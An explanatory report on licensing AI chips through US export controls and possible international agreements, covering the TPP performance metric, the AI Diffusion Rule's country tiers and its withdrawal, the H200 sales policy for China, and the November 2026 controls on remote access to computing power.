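# Licensing AI Chips by International Agreement or by National Export Controls

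## What is an AI chip export license, and who could issue one?

AI chips are data-center processors that do the arithmetic behind artificial-intelligence models. Firms sell them worldwide, but only a few companies in a few countries can design and make the best ones, so the governments of those countries can decide who gets them. They do this mainly through export licenses, which give official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Where the law requires a license, shipping without one is illegal.

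Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export its most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times. It has mostly acted alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on license applications. Governments could also negotiate access to chips. The United States has made deals with individual buyer countries, and researchers have proposed wider agreements in which many governments would share one set of rules, but no such agreement for AI chips exists yet.

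### Why governments count chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and AI chips do many of them in parallel. The H100, which the American firm Nvidia released in 2022 and analysts still use as a yardstick, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would need twelve days in theory and perhaps a month in practice, since real training runs often use less than half of peak speed. Governments therefore have much more reason to care about a warehouse full of chips than about a single one.

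Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and officials can measure computing power in operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing.

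When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules in 2023, it cited China's use of advanced computers for military planning, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and weapons design (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the newest chips, but replied that the most advanced weapons do, as do the supercomputers that help engineers design them.

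### Where the chips come from

Making a leading AI chip involves companies in at least five economies. American firms, above all Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Nearly all of these companies use TSMC to manufacture their chips, mostly in Taiwan and partly in Arizona. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron is the third supplier. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies sell equipment for coating and etching the silicon, and Japanese chemical firms dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the pattern. American companies also supply design software and much of the remaining factory equipment.

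Each of these governments could require a license for its own part of the supply chain, but none controls the whole chain. China is trying to build a complete one at home. In April 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, judged that Chinese firms could not yet build advanced chips at scale (FDD 2026). As long as that holds, a buyer refused by suppliers outside China cannot get large numbers of leading chips elsewhere.

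### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

A licensing rule needs a line between the chips it covers and the rest. BIS drew its first line in October 2022 at 4,800 "bits x TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. A commenter complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and a year later it replaced the measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

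TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third) that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each such step as two operations, so that 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the TOPS figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The server version of the H100 reaches about 494.7 MacTOPS at 16 bits, which gives

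TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

At 8 bits, the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

The US measure uses a chip's dense performance figures, which are not always the ones on its data sheet. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains that some companies publish "sparse" figures, which they reach with methods that let the chip skip part of the work. Nvidia's sparse figures for the H100 are double its dense ones and would put the TPP above 31,000.

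The stricter entry for AI chips on the US control list, 3A090.a, covers any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP of 15,830 is more than three times that threshold. The entry also covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or higher. The H100's is about 19 (15,830 / 814). Without this second test, buyers could assemble the same computing power from many small chips that each stay under 4,800. A companion entry, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-center chips that fall in either of two ranges: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

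TPP can also be added up across chips. License applicants must report the total TPP of all the chips in a shipment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Analysts similarly total computing power in "H100-equivalents", and 10,000 of these come to about 158 million TPP. In November 2026, BIS began to control chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

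### How a US license works

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A firm that wants to ship Nvidia servers to a data center in Malaysia first looks up the goods on the Commerce Control List, where chips come under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to leave out computers with only one controlled chip. BIS refused because exporters could then escape the control by building the chip into something larger.

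The list entry gives the reason for control, which for AI chips is mainly "regional stability", and the destinations that need a license. For this purpose BIS sorts countries into groups. D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, and A:5 holds close partners. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026, Malaysia is one of five extra countries for which exporters need a license, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Diversion means that chips move on to a user or country without authorization to have them. (BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, following an executive order.)

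Exporters also need a license when the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this rule in guidance of May 2026. They therefore need a license to ship the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany.

An exporter may still avoid applying for a license by using a license exception, which is a standing permission to export on stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) describes two exceptions for specified advanced chips. One lets exporters ship to certain countries of concern without notifying BIS, and the other, for China and the rest of Country Group D:5, requires notification. Data centers can also seek advance approval as "validated end users". American exporters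 can then ship to them under one general authorization instead of many separate licenses, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains.

If no exception fits, the firm applies, and BIS consults other departments before it decides. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the change to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and requires exporters to show, among other things,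 that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers. The chips stayed on the control list and exporters still needed a license, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. Reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, still faced a presumption of denial. An application to ship an H200 from Singapore to Shanghai was therefore more likely to be denied than an application to ship the same chip from California.

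Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many could reach their buyers without entering the United States. US law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods. The goods must be the direct product of US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip meets this test, because practically all the factories that make them use American tools or software. BIS wrote two new versions of the rule in October 2022, when it began the chip controls, and made further additions in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November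 2026.

American officials can also use the foreign direct product rule to pressure allies. FDD describes a bill in Congress that would give countries that make key chipmaking equipment, particularly Japan and the Netherlands, 150 days to show progress in tightening their own controls. After that, the Commerce Department would apply the rule. If the allies complied, several governments would have similar rules, most of them written by Washington.

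### Who writes the rules, and who decides a case

The possible designs differ in who writes the rules and who decides whether a particular firm may ship particular chips.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who decides a given case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National tier list | One supplier government | That government, largely in advance, by the buyer's country | The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 |
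| National license requirement for the whole world | One supplier government | That government, application by application | The worldwide requirement for 3A090.a chips, on the US books until November 2026 |
| Bilateral agreement | Supplier and buyer governments together | The supplier government, through its own licenses | The US–UAE framework |
| Common rule | Several governments together | Each member's own licensing authority | None for AI chips |
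| International license | The members of a treaty | An international body | Proposals only |

Real systems combine these forms. In 2025 the United States had what the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) called a "worldwide license requirement" for its top class of chips, and it used a list of country tiers to determine how easily each country could get them. Under a bilateral agreement, the supplying government still issues the licenses and can delay an application if relations worsen. Countries that share a common rule may interpret it differently, so a buyer refused by one authority can try another. An international body would prevent this, but governments would have to give it the power to refuse their own companies' sales.

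The phrase "global licensing" can mean either a requirement that one state imposes on exports to all countries or a system that governments negotiate. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) uses it in the first sense when it calls the AI Diffusion Rule "a global licensing regime", as does Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) with "three-tier global licensing framework". The two kinds of system differ greatly in how their rules can be changed. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Some other governments protested, but they had no vote. The 2018 act even allows BIS to change its rules without asking for comments first, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. A negotiated system would entitle its members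 to hold the United States to its commitments, but it would also take much longer to fix when smugglers found a loophole.

### What the licenses are for

Governments want different things from chip licensing, so no single design is best. The most familiar aim is to deny chips to rivals. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its November 2026 rule, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Preventing misuse is a related but broader aim. BIS worries about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, and in 2023 it also cited China's high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs. A criminal group in a friendly country could also misuse chips, and a list of hostile states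 would not prevent that.

Governments also want their companies to keep their customers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials promise in a single sentence to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep it out of the wrong hands. These goals conflict. Nvidia and Oracle fought the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Carnegie Endowment reports the industry's argument that strict conditions would drive most of the world to Chinese suppliers. Biden administration officials replied that China did not have large numbers of AI chips to export. The H200 rule of January 2026 is a compromise. It allows a seller to ship China up to half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States, which helps the seller's market share but is hard to reconcile with denying China the chips.

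Some researchers also want to limit dangerous AI development by anyone, including the suppliers' own companies. Ansari surveys such proposals, including caps on the operations a chip may perform and a treaty under which states would verify one another's compliance. National export licenses are poorly suited to this aim because they apply to chips bound for foreign countries or foreign-owned users. Most of the world's AI computing capacity was already in the United States in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Even perfect enforcement of US export controls could leave the largest American training runs unrestricted.

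## How was the AI Diffusion Rule's tier system meant to work?

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. No government has gone further in deciding on its own how many AI chips each foreign country may have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, but by then the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it. The tiers therefore never operated, so all claims about their effects, from both supporters and critics, are forecasts.

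### Three groups of countries

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters needed a license to send top-class AI chips to arms-embargoed countries such as China and, since 2023, to some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. They didn't need one to ship to Poland or Brazil. BIS (2025) extended the requirement to every destination for all chips under 3A090.a, then relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries.

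The favored group had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Exporters could ship to these countries' companies under a new license exception, but each buyer had to sign a certificate. The buyer promised that, unless BIS agreed, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these sales as free of restrictions, which was nearly true.

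BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the countries in D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. The remaining countries formed the middle group, which included India, Israel, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

BIS already considered where a buyer was headquartered, as well as where it was located, for buyers from Country Group D:5. The rule extended this to the middle tier, so a Polish firm's subsidiary in Germany could not use the exception for Germany.

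BIS also put the first controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so chip limits alone would not have stopped a foreign company from acquiring a finished model that it lacked the hardware to train. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the control covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, except those less powerful than the best openly published model.

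### National allocations and small orders

The rule allocated each country in the middle group 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,830 TPP per chip, that is about 49,900 H100s, which most commentators rounded to 50,000. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million. Officials would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached its allocation, then refuse further applications. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the allocation.

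Small orders needed no license and did not count against the allocation. Under an exception called Low Processing Performance, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm could not raise its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries.

### Validated end users

Companies that wanted far more chips could apply to become validated end users. The rule split the existing validated end user program for data centers into universal and national authorizations.

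To qualify as a universal validated end user, a company had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 favored countries. A single authorization then let it build data centers anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

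Suppose a validated American cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. BIS counted validated companies' chips separately, so those 70,000 would not have used any of the host country's allocation of 50,000. That allocation limited only what companies without validated status could buy under license, not the total number of chips in the country.

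A national validated end user could be headquartered in a middle-group country, but it needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to build. BIS gave each company an allocation per country. The allocation rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 1.58 billion (100,000) at the end of that year, 4.27 billion (270,000) at the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027.

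Both kinds of company had to meet strict security conditions. Their data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the most demanding standard in the US government's cloud security program, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS banned windows in the server core and required either a roving guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to vet staff for past work with Chinese government bodies and show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms based in D:5 countries or Macau. Twice a year they had to report how many chips they had and where. National applicants also had to submit a list of customers and explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

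Some conditions concerned the host government as much as the company. Validated end users needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and had to ensure the chips weren't used for purposes such as censorship and unlawful surveillance.

### One order for 20,000 H100s

A cloud company headquartered in Warsaw might have wanted 20,000 H100s (about 317 million TPP) for a data center in Poland in mid-2025. If BIS had enforced the rule, the company would have had four main routes to getting them.

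| Route | Chips available | Share of Poland's allocation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | About 1,700 a year | None | A signed certificate; notices to BIS |
| Ordinary license | 20,000, if the allocation has room | 40 percent | A purchase order; a license normally valid for one year |
| National validated end user | 20,000, within a company limit of 60,000 | None | Security standards, regular reports, no training of the most advanced models, and an arrangement between Poland and the United States |
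| Renting from a universal validated end user | 20,000, which the provider owns and runs | None | The provider's geographic caps; no training of the most advanced models |

Under the small-order exception, the company would have needed twelve years to collect its chips, while twelve companies with no common parent could have collected the same number in one year. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that buyers could set up shell organizations for this purpose, and proposed cutting the limit to about 300 H100s at first. BIS asked sellers to report any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), so it might have spotted the pattern, but only if someone noticed who controlled the twelve buyers.

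Under an ordinary license, this order would have competed with those of other Polish buyers for the national allocation. The allocation was large enough for two orders of this size but not three, so firms would have had a reason to apply early. BIS made hoarding harder by requiring a purchase order with each application.

With validated status, the company would have avoided this competition, but it would have had to meet the security conditions and promise not to train a model above the threshold without BIS's permission. Twenty thousand H100s at full speed can perform 10^26 operations in about 59 days, so the company could realistically have trained such a model. BIS did not require this promise for every ordinary license, although it can add conditions to any license it grants.

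Renting 20,000 H100s would have been quicker, but only from a provider that owned the equivalent of at least 286,000, because they could make up no more than 7 percent of the provider's computing power. The Polish company could have used the rented chips to run models and adapt existing ones. For the most advanced models, BIS capped the computing used for adaptation at a quarter of that used in the original training.

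If the company had built in Germany, it would have needed a license because of its Polish headquarters, but the rule was unclear about how its application would be treated. One clause set a presumption of approval for chips going to a favored country, while another applied the national allocation to applications from companies headquartered in the middle group.

### What other governments could negotiate

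BIS wrote the tiers alone but left room for agreements with other governments. A middle-group government that gave the United States certain assurances could get up to double its national allocation, or 1.58 billion TPP. If Poland's allocation had doubled, the Warsaw company's order would have used 20 percent of it instead of 40. The White House said these arrangements would align a country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule's operative text did not specify the assurances. It included a list of governments that had given them, which was blank when the rule was published.

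Agreements could have had a larger effect through the validated end-user program. Under one provision, companies from the middle group were eligible for national status only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" with the United States. Under another, the United States might only seek assurances first, so BIS had not settled whether an arrangement was required. On the stricter reading, a government that signed would have gained 50,000 H100s for its national allocation, and each company that passed the vetting could have received up to 320,000 more by 2027. If either side later withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke those companies' status.

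Signing would not have moved a country into the favored group. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the rule offered no route from one group to another. It suggested that Washington make promotion negotiable in future talks, both to strengthen its bargaining position and to avoid the impression that it meant to exclude the Global South permanently. A signatory would also have gained no say over the rule itself, and BIS would still have set the allocations for later years with other US departments.

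It is hard to know how many governments would have signed. The Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, failed to reach a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

### Arguments over the tiers

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models "in the United States and closely allied countries" while letting American AI spread. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the rule's designers assumed the next breakthroughs would depend on scale. If so, a government can control the technology by restricting only the largest clusters, while still letting most buyers have what they want. The designers also hoped to give undecided countries a reason to adopt American security standards.

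Smuggling was another argument for covering the whole world. The United States restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023 partly because chips were being diverted to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls on a few suspect countries would move smuggling elsewhere again, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America. Eighteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited diversion risks when it added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the tiers would have stopped smugglers, who could have used the small-order exception in any middle-group country.

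Companies objected to the rule's burden and warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Oracle wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with its products instead. The White House replied that the great majority of orders were small enough to need no license, and called the small-order exception an improvement on existing practice. That was true for a university in Saudi Arabia, which had needed a license for every such chip, but not for one in Poland, which had needed none and would now have had to sign a certificate. Counting orders also makes the rule look less burdensome than it was, since a handful of very large orders can hold more computing power than thousands of small ones.

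Allies objected to the tiers they were placed in. India and Israel complained, and the European Commission protested on the day of publication that the rule restricted some member states and their companies. BIS already had a list of close partners, Country Group A:5, which includes Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India, but it drew up a shorter list for AI chips that left out all four. The split also created a practical problem for the European Union. A German company that wanted to move its chips to its own data center in Warsaw would have needed US authorization, although EU law lets goods cross that border freely.

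The administration argued that the 18 favored countries had strong systems for protecting technology and shared American interests, and that the others could still buy many chips. The claim about purchases is convincing for most of the excluded European countries, at least in the short run, because most data centers contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The case for favoring only those 18 is weaker. The same analysts judged that Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe posed little risk of smuggling or poor governance, and wanted the whole European Union in the favored group.

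The equal allocations are harder to defend. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff criticized using the same figure for every country. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to exhaust its share quickly. Indian companies could in principle have grown through national validated status, but on the stricter reading of the rule, that status depended on an agreement between the Indian and American governments. A formula based on population or economic output would have been fairer to large countries, but it would also have allowed more chips into places where American officials worried about diversion.

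The Carnegie Endowment also wanted to drop the 7 percent cap on universal validated end users. It argued that the cap added little security, because these companies already had to satisfy the other conditions and keep three quarters of their chips in favored countries. But unlike the 25 percent limit, the cap prevented a cloud company from concentrating all its permitted foreign capacity in a single country, such as the United Arab Emirates. This matters more to people who fear that a host government might seize a data center or gain influence over its owner.

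Despite these complaints, the Carnegie Endowment preferred repairing the tiers to abolishing them. It warned that separate negotiations with dozens of governments would overwhelm the Commerce and State Departments and leave exporters waiting for licenses.

### Withdrawal without repeal

Early in 2025 many companies did not know whether to prepare for the rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn advised them to prepare in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, because it expected the new administration to keep enough of the framework to justify the effort. But on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to the research company Kharon, BIS complained that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised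 a formal repeal and a replacement.

Neither came for a year and a half. During that time the tiers stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and exporters had only a press release as assurance that they could disregard the text. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, considered whether the press release was itself a rule. This mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to strike the rule down.

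The Commerce Department told GAO that it had taken no final decision and had only begun the process of repeal, informing the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, so the act did not apply to it. But GAO concluded that the announcement's order not to enforce was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had asked for no comments and described no further step, and the order suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company that the tiers covered.

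The Commerce Department had relied on a test that courts use to decide when a company may sue over an agency's action. GAO replied that the test has no bearing on Congress's right to review agency actions. Its decision did not bring the tiers back into force, but it exposed a weakness of controls that one government can suspend by announcement. A foreign company deciding whether to build a secure data center could not rely on either the rule or the promise not to enforce it.

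BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access. It removed the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations, several license exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the exception for advanced compute manufacturing, which, Morrison Foerster notes, lets chipmakers ship parts and unfinished products through their supply chains. The United States also kept its legal authority over foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule.

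## What controls does the United States enforce now?

The US controls in force in December 2026 are looser than the AI Diffusion Rule for most countries and stricter for Chinese companies. Countries no longer have allocations, and exporters need no license to sell AI chips to buyers in most countries. But they need one to sell the chips to any company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever the chips will go. Since November 19 they have also needed one to supply data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.

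### The written rules and the enforced ones

BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule from May 2025 to November 2026 without repealing it. During that period, a seller still legally needed a license to ship 5,000 H100s to a Polish company, but in practice could ship them without one.

When BIS stopped enforcing its new worldwide license requirement in May 2025, exporters wondered whether an older control had gone too. Since November 17, 2023, they had needed a license to sell AI chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries or Macau. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement into the worldwide one, but only for its top class of chips. If the older control no longer applied to those chips, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany could buy H100s without a license but would still need one for weaker chips.

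The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the 2023 control still applied and that the promise not to enforce covered only sales to other buyers. "Until further notice", data centers acting in good faith did not have to switch off chips they already had. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners and to consider disclosing any past violations.

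Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). American officials disagreed about whether there had ever been an enforcement gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. BIS has the stronger legal argument because it suspended only the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements in May 2025, but it let the confusion last for a year.

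### Selling H200s to China

The January 2026 rule moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau, subject to a long list of conditions. A chip must fall below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip reads and writes its memory). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

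The Bureau of Industry and Security caps sales to China and Macau separately for each chip model. An exporter must show that the total TPP of a model shipped there is no more than half of what American customers have received since that model's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000. The cap does not reset each year, and it stops rising once Americans move on to newer chips. Nvidia could not get around it with a chip made only for China, because American customers would have received none. There is no combined cap for a seller with several eligible models.

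Every shipment must also pass a test in the United States, where an independent laboratory headquartered in the country examines a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to cross the Pacific twice to reach Shanghai. The test can catch a seller that ships a faster chip than its license allows, but officials learn nothing from it about how the buyer will use the chips.

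To control who uses the chips and for what, BIS relies on paperwork from the exporter, who must get much of the information from the Chinese buyer. The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military use, describes how the buyer will screen its customers and guard the building, and lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS plans to check these certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate", but an American exporter has few ways to find out what happens inside a Chinese data center.

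Under the rule, BIS also reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to the same company's subsidiary in Germany. BIS gave no reason for keeping the stricter policy for subsidiaries. The difference is odd if the aim is to keep chips where American officials can inspect them.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. The total would be about 750,000 chips, fifteen times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Poland for three years. In July 2026 a US trade official said that very few had been delivered, and on September 19 Chinese customs was still blocking them. The United States can stop a sale on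 its own but needs the buyer's government to allow one, so the cap on sales had made little practical difference by September.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A data center in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

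The November rule restricts this and has been in force since November 19, though some news reports call it "proposed". BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while BIS collects public comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and BIS can revise the rule afterward.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. Running at full speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and more than four years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run models for many users or train modest ones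 without the exporter needing a license, but not enough to train the largest models in a reasonable time.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data center in Warsaw that bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve Polish banks would itself need a license to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company now, even if it broke no rule when it bought them. The rule still applies if the chips are built into foreign-made servers. It applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that an American company installs in Virginia.

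BIS tried to prevent customers from splitting their orders. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites is over the limit. If it rents 500 from each of two unconnected providers, it appears to stay under. It would have trouble training one large model that way, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at both sites.

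The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to review applications under the new control case by case. A Chinese company that would almost certainly fail to get a license to buy B200s therefore has some chance of renting them. A reasonable argument for this difference, though BIS does not make it in the rule's opening summary, is that the chips' owner can cut off a renter's access but cannot easily recover chips sold to a buyer in China.

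BIS does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. It considers them a smaller threat to national security. Companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations, therefore do not need a license for this use. But the same chips can also train a language model, so someone has to check which job is running, and the data center may not be able to tell without inspecting its customer's work.

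Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. The public comment period ends 29 days before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to correct the threshold or the definition of linked data centers.

The rule also leaves some doubt about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on this "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to contest those statements.

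### Five more countries

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

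Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with AI chips without a license, while a Malaysian, German or Japanese competitor has to apply for one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, large cloud companies from Germany and Japan could have become universal validated end users on nearly the same terms as American ones. The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, since US authorities can punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

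BIS closed off another route, in which a company in one of these countries designs its own AI chip and has it made in Taiwan. Manufacturers and packagers already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled data-center chip unless they could show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license.

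### Is this still a tier system?

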